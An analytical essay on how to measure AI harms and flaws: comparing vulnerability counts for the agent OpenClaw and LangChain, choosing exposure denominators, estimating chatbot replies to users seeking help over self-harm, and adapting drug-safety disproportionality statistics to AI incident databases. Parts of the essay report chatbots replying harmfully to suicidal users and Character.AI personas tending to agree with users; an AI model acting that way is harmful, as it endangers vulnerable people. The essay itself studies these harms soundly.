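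In *Dangerous by Default*, a March 2026 post for the security-training company SecDim, Hamza nevertheless attributes OpenClaw's record to its design. The post compares OpenClaw with LangChain, an open-source library used since October 2022 to build applications on language models. LangChain had about 20 CVE records in its lifetime, or 0.5 a month. OpenClaw had 104 advisories in 18 days of February, which the post rounds to "100+" a month. By these figures, OpenClaw's rate was about 200 times LangChain's.

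That calculation compares OpenClaw's advisories with LangChain's CVE records. Only 28 of OpenClaw's 104 flaws had CVE identifiers at the time. Counting only those, and treating the 18 days as a whole month, lowers the ratio to about 56. The post also compares OpenClaw's busiest weeks with LangChain's entire history. Spreading the 28 records over the three months since OpenClaw's first release lowers the ratio to about 20.

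The gap remains even with the arithmetic corrected. Many of the missing identifiers were assigned later, and by early May OpenClaw had 413 CVE records, or about 75 a month over its five and a half months of existence. That is 150 times LangChain's rate as of March. AISLE's 15 finds don't explain the gap either. Without them, there would still have been 58 advisories in the first 17 days, or about 100 a month.

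Hamza answers the objection that OpenClaw attracted more researchers by noting that LangChain was also among the fastest-growing projects of its kind, and concludes that the difference is "design, not attention". But LangChain grew fastest in 2023, before AI systems could find flaws in large numbers. Two projects that are equally popular in their first months can get very different amounts of scrutiny if those months are three years apart. A fairer test would compare the records both projects gained in the same months of 2026 and adjust for the number of people searching each one.

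The code differs as well. Hamza reports that OpenClaw's maintainers openly accept AI-generated contributions, and suspects that security review has not kept up. OpenClaw also supports 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for checking who may send instructions. That part of the program accounts for 119 of the 470 advisories, which Suwansathit and colleagues trace to a single recurring mistake. As in the example of the two messaging programs, a design with one shared check might have had the same weakness but far fewer records.

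LangChain and OpenClaw also do different jobs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that developers build a library such as LangChain into their applications and decide what those applications may do. OpenClaw is a finished program that runs with all the privileges of its user. If a developer builds an unsafe agent with LangChain, any record of the mistake will normally name that agent, not LangChain. A library could therefore have few records while the products built on it have many.

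This last difference is the best reason to think that OpenClaw really is more dangerous. Hamza notes that OpenClaw can run commands on the user's computer by default, whereas in LangChain a developer has to enable this. A flaw in OpenClaw can therefore do more damage, and we can tell this from the two designs alone. It doesn't follow that OpenClaw has 200 times as many flaws, or even 20 times as many.

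One team could provide stronger evidence by examining OpenClaw and a finished agent built on LangChain with similar powers, using the same tools and spending equal time on each. The team would confirm each flaw, count flaws under one set of rules, and report the totals by severity, underlying cause and amount of code. The auditing tool that Zhang and colleagues built would bias the comparison, because they derived its rules from OpenClaw's advisories. Data on actual break-ins per installation would also help, since a flaw that attackers regularly exploit matters more than one nobody can use in practice. If OpenClaw did much worse on both measures, attention would no longer be a plausible explanation.

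### Whether counts can still be useful

Communications of the ACM's *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* makes the general case against such comparisons. The column points out that most records describe flaws already fixed, and it asks readers to choose between two aircraft. The first aircraft's mechanic gives a polished presentation and claims to have found no problems, while the second's has ten years of notes on every fault and repair. Most people would choose the second aircraft, although a ranking by recorded faults would favour the first.

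The column also warns that if managers or customers punish a team for every flaw it admits, the team will stop looking for flaws or stop reporting them. An AI company can avoid reporting flaws without breaking any rules, for example by fixing its servers quietly or defining its disclosure policy narrowly. A buyer who chose the product with the fewest records would be rewarding that behaviour.

The argument is persuasive against comparisons between products, but it doesn't make the records worthless. People who maintain software need to know how many repairs are waiting, whatever the reason for the number. The column itself proposes another use, which is to look for mistakes that a project keeps repeating:

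type recidivism = records of a type the project has had before / all records

A high value suggests that the developers patch one flaw at a time without dealing with the cause. If a project has no records, the measure is undefined, so an unexamined product can't get a perfect score. The same types of flaw seem to recur in OpenClaw. Hamza put 36 of the 104 February flaws into three standard categories, so at least 33 of those 36 repeated an earlier type.

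The share of a product's records that repeat an earlier type of flaw also depends on scrutiny. Suppose that two products are equally prone to the same ten types of flaw. Researchers find 20 flaws in the first and 100 in the second, and all ten types appear in both. Ten of the first product's 20 records are repeats (50%), compared with 90 of the second's 100 (90%). The second product looks worse only because researchers examined it more. Comparing the first 20 records of each would remove most of that effect, but a finder whose tool specialises in one type of flaw could still raise the share by reporting dozens of examples.

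The date of the vulnerable code helps to tell these cases apart. If a project fixes a mistake and then makes it again in new code, its developers have not learned from the first report. If the repeats were all in the program before that report, they may only show that someone searched the existing code systematically. flyingpenguin describes both patterns in OpenClaw, where some kinds of flaw stopped appearing once the project had fixed them, but missing permission checks turned up again with each new messaging platform. The recurring missing checks are evidence of a weakness in how the project develops software, and would be even if the project had far fewer records.

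## Dividing counts by use and deployment

The simplest way to compare systems that get different amounts of use is to divide each one's incident count by its exposure. From the identity for expected records:

expected records / exposure = harm rate × recording probability

Dividing an incident or vulnerability count by a measure of use or deployment gives a recorded rate. If the measure is suitable, the rate doesn't depend on how much people use the system, though it still depends on scrutiny.

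### Choosing a denominator

Analysts should divide incidents by the number of opportunities for the harm in question, as they divide car crashes by miles driven. Santoro shows how hard it is to count those opportunities for AI in hospitals. An analyst could count every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active.

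Suppose that in one year at a hospital, AI is involved in 10 injuries, 10,000 encounters and 40,000 decisions, and produces 2 million outputs. The rate is one injury per 1,000 encounters, per 4,000 decisions or per 200,000 outputs. A vendor could halve the last rate by doubling its software's outputs, even if no clinician sees the added ones. Decisions are the best unit for harm from bad advice, because that is where the advice can affect the patient. However, most electronic health records don't flag which decisions involved AI.

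Counting adopters is usually easier than counting uses, but less informative. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That share can hardly grow, but AI could screen many times more applicants.

The numerator and denominator should also cover the same population. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides AIID incidents involving generative AI by business spending on access to AI models. From 2023 to 2025, the incidents roughly doubled and the spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell by 91%. But most of the incidents involve consumers, whose use isn't part of that spending. The paper's broader index adds consumer use to the denominator, and lawsuits and company disclosures to the numerator. It fell by about 80%. The paper also divides OpenAI's moderation figures by the number of ChatGPT messages, so that both come from one company. That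 ratio fell by only 12.5%, but it covers a single year, and better detection may have inflated the moderation figures.

Finally, both numbers should cover the same period. When Mengesha and colleagues studied AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, they started each year in November to match Verizon's annual breach report. But the population data were still incomplete. Recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches had no company size recorded, so the researchers couldn't tell whether large companies had become safer, and declined to give a trend.

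### The SORT format

To make these choices explicit, Mengesha and colleagues write each question in a format called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The template is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Their question about chatbots and self-harm has these parts:

| Part | Chatbot example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
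| Risk event | The chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | Calendar year |

The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines what to count as harm. Here the harm is a bad reply, whether or not the user was injured. A question about suicide attempts among teenagers who confide in chatbots would need a different numerator and denominator.

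### Chatbots and self-harm

No company or agency publishes the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from several sources. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, of whom about 18% were in the United States. It received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services, so the researchers scaled up its US user count to get about 34 million US users for all chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to get about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024. By December 2025, their estimates had risen to about 243 million US users and 364,000 such conversations a week.

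For the harm, the researchers used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT replied badly. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gives the annual totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 / 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

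Total harm grew even though the average conversation became safer. Repeating the calculation by month gives an increase from roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 to 650,000 in July 2025, then a fall to 130,000 in December 2025. The annual totals don't show this reversal, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

The 0.60 for 2024 is an assumption, because the researchers multiplied the number of conversations by 60% and then divided by the same number. In 2025, the user numbers only determine how much weight each month gets. The fall in the harm rate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed reply rates.

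Those rates are probably too high, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Part of the downward trend has better support. OpenAI estimates that its October update reduced unsatisfactory replies in actual use by 65%, close to the assumed fall from 20% to 8%. The evidence is weaker for the earlier and larger fall, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October model found 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas the assumed rates imply 87% fewer. If we use the clinicians' figure and assume no improvement before October, the harm rate for 2025 is about 0.49, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

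Another assumption is that every chatbot resembles ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the share of conversations with no direct data doubled. Character.AI is a particular concern because it is popular with teenagers and its personas tend to agree with users. However, if the figures for ChatGPT are right, the overall rate fell no matter how bad the other chatbots were, as long as they didn't get worse.

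The 0.15% figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI published it in October 2025 and the researchers applied it to both years. One survey found that the share of US adults using chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and December 2025, to 32%. If users were also less likely to discuss suicide with chatbots in 2024, exposure more than tripled. Growth in harmful conversations would then be higher by about the same factor, so the harm rate would hardly change.

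Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty with a simulation that treats each of the four totals as a range. They guess that the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and classifies each draw as "mitigating" if exposure rose and the harm rate fell, or "escalating" if both rose. They report weights of 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

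The 58.6% is lower than the probability the simulation implies. With those ranges, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The researchers then deliberately penalize disagreement among the draws by reducing the total weight on the classified outcomes to about 68% (82% minus 14%) and labeling the remainder unclassifiable.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of US users, both totals are too high, and the error largely cancels in the harm rate. The main uncertainty is in the reply rates, for which they have no formal error estimate.

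### Weak proxies for use

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source projects for swapping faces or cloning voices as a proxy. They added up the projects' GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project or show appreciation, and halved each star's weight every 24 months to reflect ageing software. They used the weighted total as the exposure for 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID.

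GitHub stars measure attention better than use. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found only a moderate correlation between stars and use. People can also buy stars, and He and colleagues identified 6 million suspected fakes from July 2019 to December 2024, some of them promoting AI projects. Even a genuine star doesn't show how much someone used a project, such as how many deepfakes they made with it.

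Abraham and colleagues also rescaled their index to run from 10 to 100, so exposure in the highest month is always ten times that in the lowest, however much the star counts changed. If the use of deepfake tools grew a hundredfold, the adjustment would remove far too little of the growth in incidents.

The analysis found that in March 2022 incidents rose above the level its model predicted and, on average, stayed above it until the data ended in September 2025. The model accounted for the star index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth growth trend. The shift also appears under other settings, though its date moves by several months. The researchers link the shift to the release of tools such as Roop, but their list of projects dates Roop's surge in popularity to 2023.

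As Abraham and colleagues describe them, these results show a change in reporting relative to interest in the tools. They can't establish whether the average deepfake became more harmful. Between February and September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any phase, yet the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the star index had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

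Downloads are somewhat closer to use. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. But download counts omit the use of online services that need no download, and downloads of these image models would be a poor denominator for scams that use cloned voices.

Rates of deliberate harm are especially difficult to calculate because attackers don't report failed attempts. For deepfake investment scams, the right denominator is the number of attempts that reach people. Mengesha and colleagues could much more easily get the number of US adults who use the internet, 249 million, but it had stayed flat. FBI complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, so dividing by internet users would make the risk appear to rise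 by half. But if scammers had made three times as many attempts, the chance that any one attempt succeeded would have fallen by half. The researchers suspected that attempts had grown faster than losses but classified the trend as unknown.

### Denominators for software flaws

Dividing by use makes sense for incidents because each use is a new chance for something to go wrong. It makes less sense for flaws, because a new user doesn't add a flaw to the code. Suppose two products each have 50 flaws, but one has 10 million users and the other has 100,000. The first has 5 flaws per million users and the second has 500, although their code may be equally bad. If the first product doubled its users, its flaws per user would halve, while the damage an attacker could do would roughly double.

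The right denominator depends on the question:

| Question | Denominator |
|---|---|
| How many flaws does the code contain? | Lines of code |
| How quickly do developers add flaws? | Lines added or changed |
| How hard is it to find a flaw? | Hours or money spent searching |
| How much damage do flaws cause? | Installations in use |

Lines of code are easy to count but not equally important. *Security Incentivization* (2026), a study of whether small payments lead programmers to write safer code, measured security warnings per line. It notes that a few lines of login code may deserve more attention than many lines that draw the screen.

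Search effort is a better basis for comparing discoveries. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared search techniques on one Java application by the number of vulnerabilities that students reported per hour. An evaluator could use the same measure to compare products. If equally skilled teams found 20 flaws in one product in 100 hours and 20 in another in 400 hours, flaws in the second took four times as long to find. The second product might have fewer flaws, or earlier researchers might have already removed the easy ones.

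For AI-assisted searches, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that developers publish not only the hours spent searching but also the number of runs, the cost of the failed runs, and the time maintainers spent reviewing reports. Publishing only the successful runs makes flaws look easier to find than they are.

Damage depends on the number of installations and on which vulnerabilities attackers choose to exploit. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reports that attackers ever exploit under 6% of vulnerabilities, and argues that market share guides their choices. A buyer would therefore learn more from break-ins per installation than from flaws per installation, although an unpopular product might have a low break-in rate only because attackers haven't bothered with it.

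### How precise is a rate?

In the running example, dividing by exposure reverses the two systems' ranking. A's 60 records become 0.6 per million uses, and B's 20 become 1.0 per million.

Chance affects both figures. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For a count n and an exposure E, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs

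from (n / E) ÷ exp(1.96 / √n) to (n / E) × exp(1.96 / √n)

This gives 0.47 to 0.77 for A and 0.65 to 1.55 for B. The intervals overlap, but the rates could still differ. To test this, the analyst needs an interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's, which is 1.67. The same method with √(1/60 + 1/20) in place of 1/√n gives 1.0 to 2.8, so the data only just support a lower rate for A.

The formula fails when the count is zero, but a zero still gives some evidence about the rate. A system with a true recorded rate of 3 / E would have about a 5% chance of producing no records. A new chatbot with no incidents in a million uses could therefore easily have a true recorded rate of 2 per million, which is worse than either A or B.

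Real incidents cluster more than a Poisson distribution predicts, partly because one famous case prompts reports of others. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of their incident counts was 12 to 14 times the mean, with much of the excess due to growth over time. In their deepfake model, which adjusts for exposure, trend and media attention, the ratio was 1.85. Multiplying the variance by 1.85 widens the interval for B's rate relative to A's to 0.8–3.3. This includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

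None of these intervals accounts for errors in the exposure figures or for unequal recording. B's true harm rate is five times A's, and even the wider interval excludes that ratio. Ten times as many records from the same sources would only narrow the Poisson interval to between 1.4 and 2.0, still far from 5.

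## Disproportionality analysis: comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have long had to look for harmful side effects without a reliable denominator. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to national and international databases. The largest, the World Health Organization's VigiBase, has received more than 30 million reports since 1968 (Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2025, *SurVigilance*). These databases hold little information on how many people took each drug and have no comparison group of people who did not take it (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*). Many reactions also go unreported. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) cites studies in which as few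 as 1 in 70 reactions reached the database.

Regulators therefore use the reports alone to check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. If liver damage accounts for 20% of the reports on one painkiller and 5% of the reports on all other drugs, the difference warrants investigation, even if nobody knows how many people took the painkiller. Statisticians call this method disproportionality analysis. AI incident databases have the same gaps, so it is an obvious method to try on them.

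### The two-by-two table

For AI, a system replaces the drug and a type of harm replaces the reaction. In an invented example, a database holds 2,000 incidents, of which 200 involve a particular chatbot and 130 involve self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other harm types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 90 | d = 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 130 | 1,870 | 2,000 |

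Each incident should appear in the table once. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs that may cause muscle breakdown, removed duplicate reports and counted only the main suspect drug in each. An analyst of AI incidents would have to merge AIM's entries for the same event and decide whether to count each incident under the company that built the model or the one that deployed it.

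### Four measures

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the ratio of the two shares. Evans, Waller and Davis developed it using the UK's database of side effects (*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, 2001).

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.0

Tan and colleagues' review gives the PRR formula with the rows and columns swapped. That version would produce 3.6 here, so it is worth checking which one a study used.

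The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The chatbot has one self-harm report for every 4 others, while the other systems have one for every 19.

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = 4.75

Swapping rows and columns doesn't change the ROR. The limits of its approximate 95% confidence interval are the ROR divided by and multiplied by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which here gives 3.2 to 7.1.

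The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number we would expect if systems and harm types were unrelated. The chatbot accounts for 10% of all reports, so we would expect it to account for 10% of the 130 self-harm reports, or 13. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. Bate, Lindquist and Edwards (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, introduced the approach with a fuller statistical model. A common simplified version, which *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* uses for a class of diabetes drugs, adds a half to both numbers:

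IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(40.5 / 13.5) = 1.58

Its lower 95% limit, written IC025, is IC − 3.3 / (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5, or 1.06 here.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also starts from observed over expected, but it uses the whole database to decide how far to trust each ratio. DuMouchel proposed the method in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) and applied it to a table of 1,398 drugs and 952 reactions, in which most cells held a count of 0 or 1. The calculation has three steps:

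1. Assume that the count for each pair follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × expected, where λ is the true ratio for that pair.
2. Estimate how λ varies across the whole table. The model mixes two gamma distributions, which typically describe a large group of pairs with λ near 1 and a small group with higher values.
3. Combine that distribution with each pair's own count to get a range of plausible values for λ. The EBGM is the geometric mean of this range, and EB05 is the value that λ has a 95% chance of exceeding.

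One two-by-two table is not enough to calculate an EBGM, because the second step needs all the other pairs. If we skip that step and assume a single gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to 0.5, the chatbot's EBGM is about 3.0 and its EB05 is about 2.3. For real data, the free software described in *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) fits the full model.

A pair that passes a chosen threshold is a "signal", meaning a reason to investigate. These are common thresholds:

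| Measure | Threshold for a signal | The chatbot and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR at least 2, at least 3 reports, chi-squared at least 4 | 4.0, 40 reports, chi-squared 67 |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1 | 3.2 |
| IC | IC025 above 0 | 1.06 |
| EBGM | EB05 above 2 | About 2.3, on the simple assumption |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if system and harm type were unrelated. The PRR rule comes from Evans and colleagues. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* uses the other thresholds, but also requires an ROR of at least 3 and treats a signal as high-confidence only if it passes on all four measures.

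The threshold for a signal varies widely between studies. A study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue required at least three reports and a lower limit for the PRR above 1, while the muscle-breakdown study required more than 100 reports. The chatbot's 40 self-harm reports would be a signal under the first rule but not the second.

### How well the method works for drugs

Evans and colleagues tested the PRR on 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports. It produced 481 signals, of which 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% (about 80) needed further investigation. The large share of known side effects suggests that the method finds real effects, though doctors may also be more likely to report a reaction they have heard of. The signals that needed investigation were few enough to check by hand.

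Bate and colleagues applied their method to a quarterly update of the WHO database, which then held nearly two million reports. It flagged 1,004 drug-reaction pairs, of which 307 involved potentially serious reactions. Of those 307 pairs, 53 involved new drugs, and 12 of the 53 were missing from the reference works the team consulted. The WHO programme has used the method routinely since 1998, and *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) reports that it gave early signals of reactions that were later established, such as glaucoma in people taking topiramate.

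The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes an especially informative comparison between propylthiouracil and methimazole, which doctors had used interchangeably for over 60 years to treat children with an overactive thyroid. Propylthiouracil had much higher EBGM values for severe liver injury. Because both drugs treated the same disease in similar patients, differences between the patients were a less likely explanation for the higher values. Doctors now use propylthiouracil much less.

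Even so, the FDA warns that such a statistical association "cannot be interpreted as causal or related to risk". Its staff follow up on signals by reading the individual reports and looking for evidence elsewhere.

### Why small counts need shrinking

*Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) gives an example of two pairs that both have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1,000. One has a single report where we would expect 0.001, and the other has 100 reports where we would expect 0.1. One mistaken report could have produced the first result, but it would take about a hundred to produce the second.

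Adding 0.5 to each observed and expected count, as in the simplified IC, gives ratios of 3 and 168. This adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls every ratio toward 1, most strongly where there is least data. Tan and colleagues show where the 0.5 comes from. If an analyst starts with a gamma distribution whose shape and rate are both 0.5 and updates it on the data, the updated distribution has a mean of exactly (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5).

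The EBGM can shrink ratios based on small counts much further. In the FDA's data, a pair with two reports needed a ratio of about 10,000 before its EBGM exceeded 5, while a ratio of about 10 was enough for a pair with 20 reports.

AI databases would need this protection because many systems have only a handful of incidents. Suppose a little-known chatbot has six reports, three of them about self-harm, and the other systems' reports are unchanged. Its PRR is 10, and it passes all three of Evans and colleagues' criteria. Its IC025 is 0.04, which barely passes, and its EB05 under the simple gamma assumption is about 1.3, which is too low to pass. If an editor had combined the three self-harm reports into one entry, the PRR signal would also disappear.

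Shrinkage also limits the false signals that come from testing many pairs at once. An analyst with 50 systems and 20 harm types has 1,000 pairs to test. Even if no system were associated with any harm type, about 25 pairs could have an ROR with a lower limit above 1 by chance. Tan and colleagues note that the PRR and ROR don't adjust for this because they treat each pair separately.

However, the EBGM may not work well on a small AI database. DuMouchel had more than a million pairs to estimate how λ varies. A table of 20 companies and seven harm types has only 140 pairs, so the estimate, and the amount of shrinkage that depends on it, would be much less certain.

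### What cancels out

These measures are appealing mainly because some kinds of unequal attention don't affect them. The table below varies the number of reports in the chatbot example while keeping the danger the same.

| Change in reporting | a | b | c | d | PRR | ROR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 90 | 1,710 | 4.0 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| Five times as many reports of this chatbot | 200 | 800 | 90 | 1,710 | 4.0 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
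| Twice as many reports of self-harm, for every system | 80 | 160 | 180 | 1,710 | 3.5 | 4.75 | 1.43 |
| Twice as many reports of self-harm, for this chatbot only | 80 | 160 | 90 | 1,710 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 1.97 |

If journalists report five times as many of the chatbot's harms of every kind, its PRR and ROR stay the same. If they report twice as many self-harm cases for every system, the ROR still doesn't change, but the PRR falls to 3.5 because self-harm now makes up 33% of the chatbot's reports and 9.5% of the others'. If they report twice as many self-harm cases for this chatbot only, its ROR doubles.

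To see why, take two systems, A and B. Let E and F be their exposures, r₁ and r₂ system A's harm rates for self-harm and for one other type of harm, and s₁ and s₂ the same rates for B. Assume that each recording probability is a factor for the system (u for A, w for B) times a factor for the harm type (v₁ or v₂). By the identity for expected records, the four cells are:

| | Self-harm | Other harm |
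|---|---|---|
| System A | a = E × r₁ × u × v₁ | b = E × r₂ × u × v₂ |
| System B | c = F × s₁ × w × v₁ | d = F × s₂ × w × v₂ |

In the fraction ad / bc, the factors E, F, u, w, v₁ and v₂ each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, which leaves

ROR = (r₁ / r₂) / (s₁ / s₂)

The ROR therefore compares how each system's harm is divided between the two types, and doesn't depend on exposure or on either kind of recording factor. In the PRR, system A's share is r₁v₁ / (r₁v₁ + r₂v₂), so exposure and the system factor cancel but the harm-type factors remain.

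The difference between the PRR and the ROR matters more for AI than for drugs. The two are nearly equal when a reaction makes up a tiny share of all reports, but AI databases often use a few broad categories, so one category can hold a large share of reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker in which 567 of 1,498 incidents (38%) fall under "malicious actors". If that were the share among other systems, a system whose incidents all fell in this category would have a PRR of only 2.6. A system with twice the usual share would have a PRR of 2 and an ROR of about 5.

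The IC is a poor choice for comparing systems that get very different amounts of attention. In the table it fell from 1.58 to 0.95 when reports of the chatbot rose fivefold, because the chatbot's own reports count toward the expected count. The EBGM has the same weakness. If a system accounts for half of all reports, its observed count can never be more than twice the expected count, so its EB05 will almost never exceed 2. A product that dominates the database could therefore have a serious and unusual problem without producing a signal.

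### When the cancellation fails

The derivation assumes that attention to a system raises the recording probability of all its harms by the same factor. Van der Heijden and colleagues, who derived the result for drugs, give a counterexample. Hair loss is common in chemotherapy, but doctors rarely report it because patients expect it and need the treatment. Terbinafine, a drug for fungal nail infections, seldom causes hair loss, but when it does, people are much more likely to complain. The reporting rate depends on the combination of drug and reaction, so it doesn't cancel. Publicity about one type of harm from one chatbot could similarly raise the recording probability for that combination alone.

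An analyst can still calculate how large such an effect would have to be to explain the result. If the chatbot's self-harm cases were k times as likely to be recorded as the two separate factors imply, the ROR would be k times too high. Extra attention would explain the whole result if k were 4.75, and its lower limit if k were 3.2. Van der Heijden and colleagues use this reasoning for diclofenac, a painkiller with an ROR of 10.8 for severe allergic reactions, and judge it unlikely that selective reporting alone could have produced so high a figure.

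Exposure can also fail to cancel when people use systems for different things, because the derivation uses only one exposure figure for each system. In the Dutch reports that van der Heijden and colleagues analysed, diuretics had an ROR of 1.58 for signs of heart failure, which is unsurprising because doctors prescribe diuretics to people with heart failure. Similarly, a chatbot designed for emotional support will have more conversations about suicide than a coding assistant, so it could have a high ROR for self-harm even if it handled each one better.

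Comparing two RORs can remove some of these problems. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that the ROR for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 among patients who took no anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who did. Suppose doctors are unusually likely to report heart failure in patients on diuretics, and equally so in both groups. That bias multiplies both RORs by the same amount, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio of 2.35 suggests the painkillers make the association stronger.

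An analyst might compare a chatbot's ROR for self-harm before and after its developer added a memory feature. If that chatbot's self-harm cases drew the same extra attention in both periods, the effect would cancel out. The comparison would fail if the new feature itself drew more attention to those cases, as a controversial feature probably would.

### Pooling other systems

Most analyses compare a system with everything else in the database rather than with one other system. The system's own exposure and system factor still cancel, as do the factors for the two harm types. The exposures and system factors of the comparison systems no longer cancel, and they determine how much weight each of those systems gets.

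Suppose that the "other systems" in the example are just two products, B and C:

| | Self-harm | Other harm types | Chatbot's ROR against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 30 | 1,470 | 12.25 |
| System C | 60 | 240 | 1.0 |
| B and C together | 90 | 1,710 | 4.75 |

The chatbot has the same mix of harms as C and a very different mix from B. If C became popular and its reports of every kind rose fivefold, the pooled counts would be 330 and 2,670, and the chatbot's ROR would fall to 2.0 even though the chatbot had not changed. Publishing the ROR against each large competitor alongside the pooled figure would show readers how much the pooled figure depends on which competitors receive the most reports.

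Pooling the other harm types causes a similar problem. Suppose the chatbot's remaining incidents are mostly scams, which usually get into the database, and those of other systems are mostly discrimination, which usually does not. The recording factor for "other harm" then differs between the rows of the table, so it no longer cancels. Comparing self-harm with one other well-defined harm type avoids this but leaves fewer reports.

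### The cost of cancelling

The ROR removes the overall level of danger along with exposure and attention. Suppose the chatbot became ten times as dangerous in every category. It would then have 400 self-harm reports and 1,600 others, and its ROR would still be (400 × 1,710) / (1,600 × 90) = 4.75. In the running example, system B caused five times as much harm per use as system A. If that held for every type of harm, the ROR between them would be 1 for each type, and the analysis would not suggest that B was worse.

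Making the chatbot safer can even strengthen its signal for self-harm. Suppose its developer halves every other harm and leaves self-harm unchanged. The 160 other reports become 80, and the ROR for self-harm doubles to 9.5.

A system also can't have an above-average share of reports for every type of harm, because its shares must add up to 100%. If self-harm makes up more of its reports than of other systems' reports, some other type of harm must make up less. Counting signals is therefore not a valid way to rank systems, because a system that was worse than the others by the same factor for every type of harm would have no signals.

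Disproportionality analysis can suggest which type of harm to investigate in a given system. A regulator with few inspectors could reasonably start with the chatbot's handling of self-harm. But a buyer who wants to know whether the chatbot is safer than a rival needs a harm rate, which the reporting odds ratio (ROR) can't provide.

### Has anyone tried it on AI incidents?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to calculate a PRR, ROR, IC or EBGM for AI incidents, but researchers have already done much of the necessary coding. Allmendinger and colleagues labelled 1,901 incidents with a type of risk and the companies that provided or deployed the system, which is enough to fill in a two-by-two table for each company and risk. They selected incidents that they could match to companies' securities filings, so "all other systems" would cover only those of other listed companies.

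*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* comes close to disproportionality analysis in its study of incidents involving children. It counts how often each category of harm occurs with each type of system failure. But a combination can be frequent because both of its parts are. If 400 of 1,000 incidents involved psychological harm and 500 involved harmful content, we would expect about 200 to involve both if the two were unrelated. A count of 150 would look large but be lower than expected. Dividing each count by its expected value would separate such cases from real associations.

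The deepfake analysis by Abraham and colleagues estimates exposure and media attention instead of trying to cancel them out. It can therefore address whether a risk is growing, which an ROR cannot, but its results are only as good as its proxies for exposure and attention.

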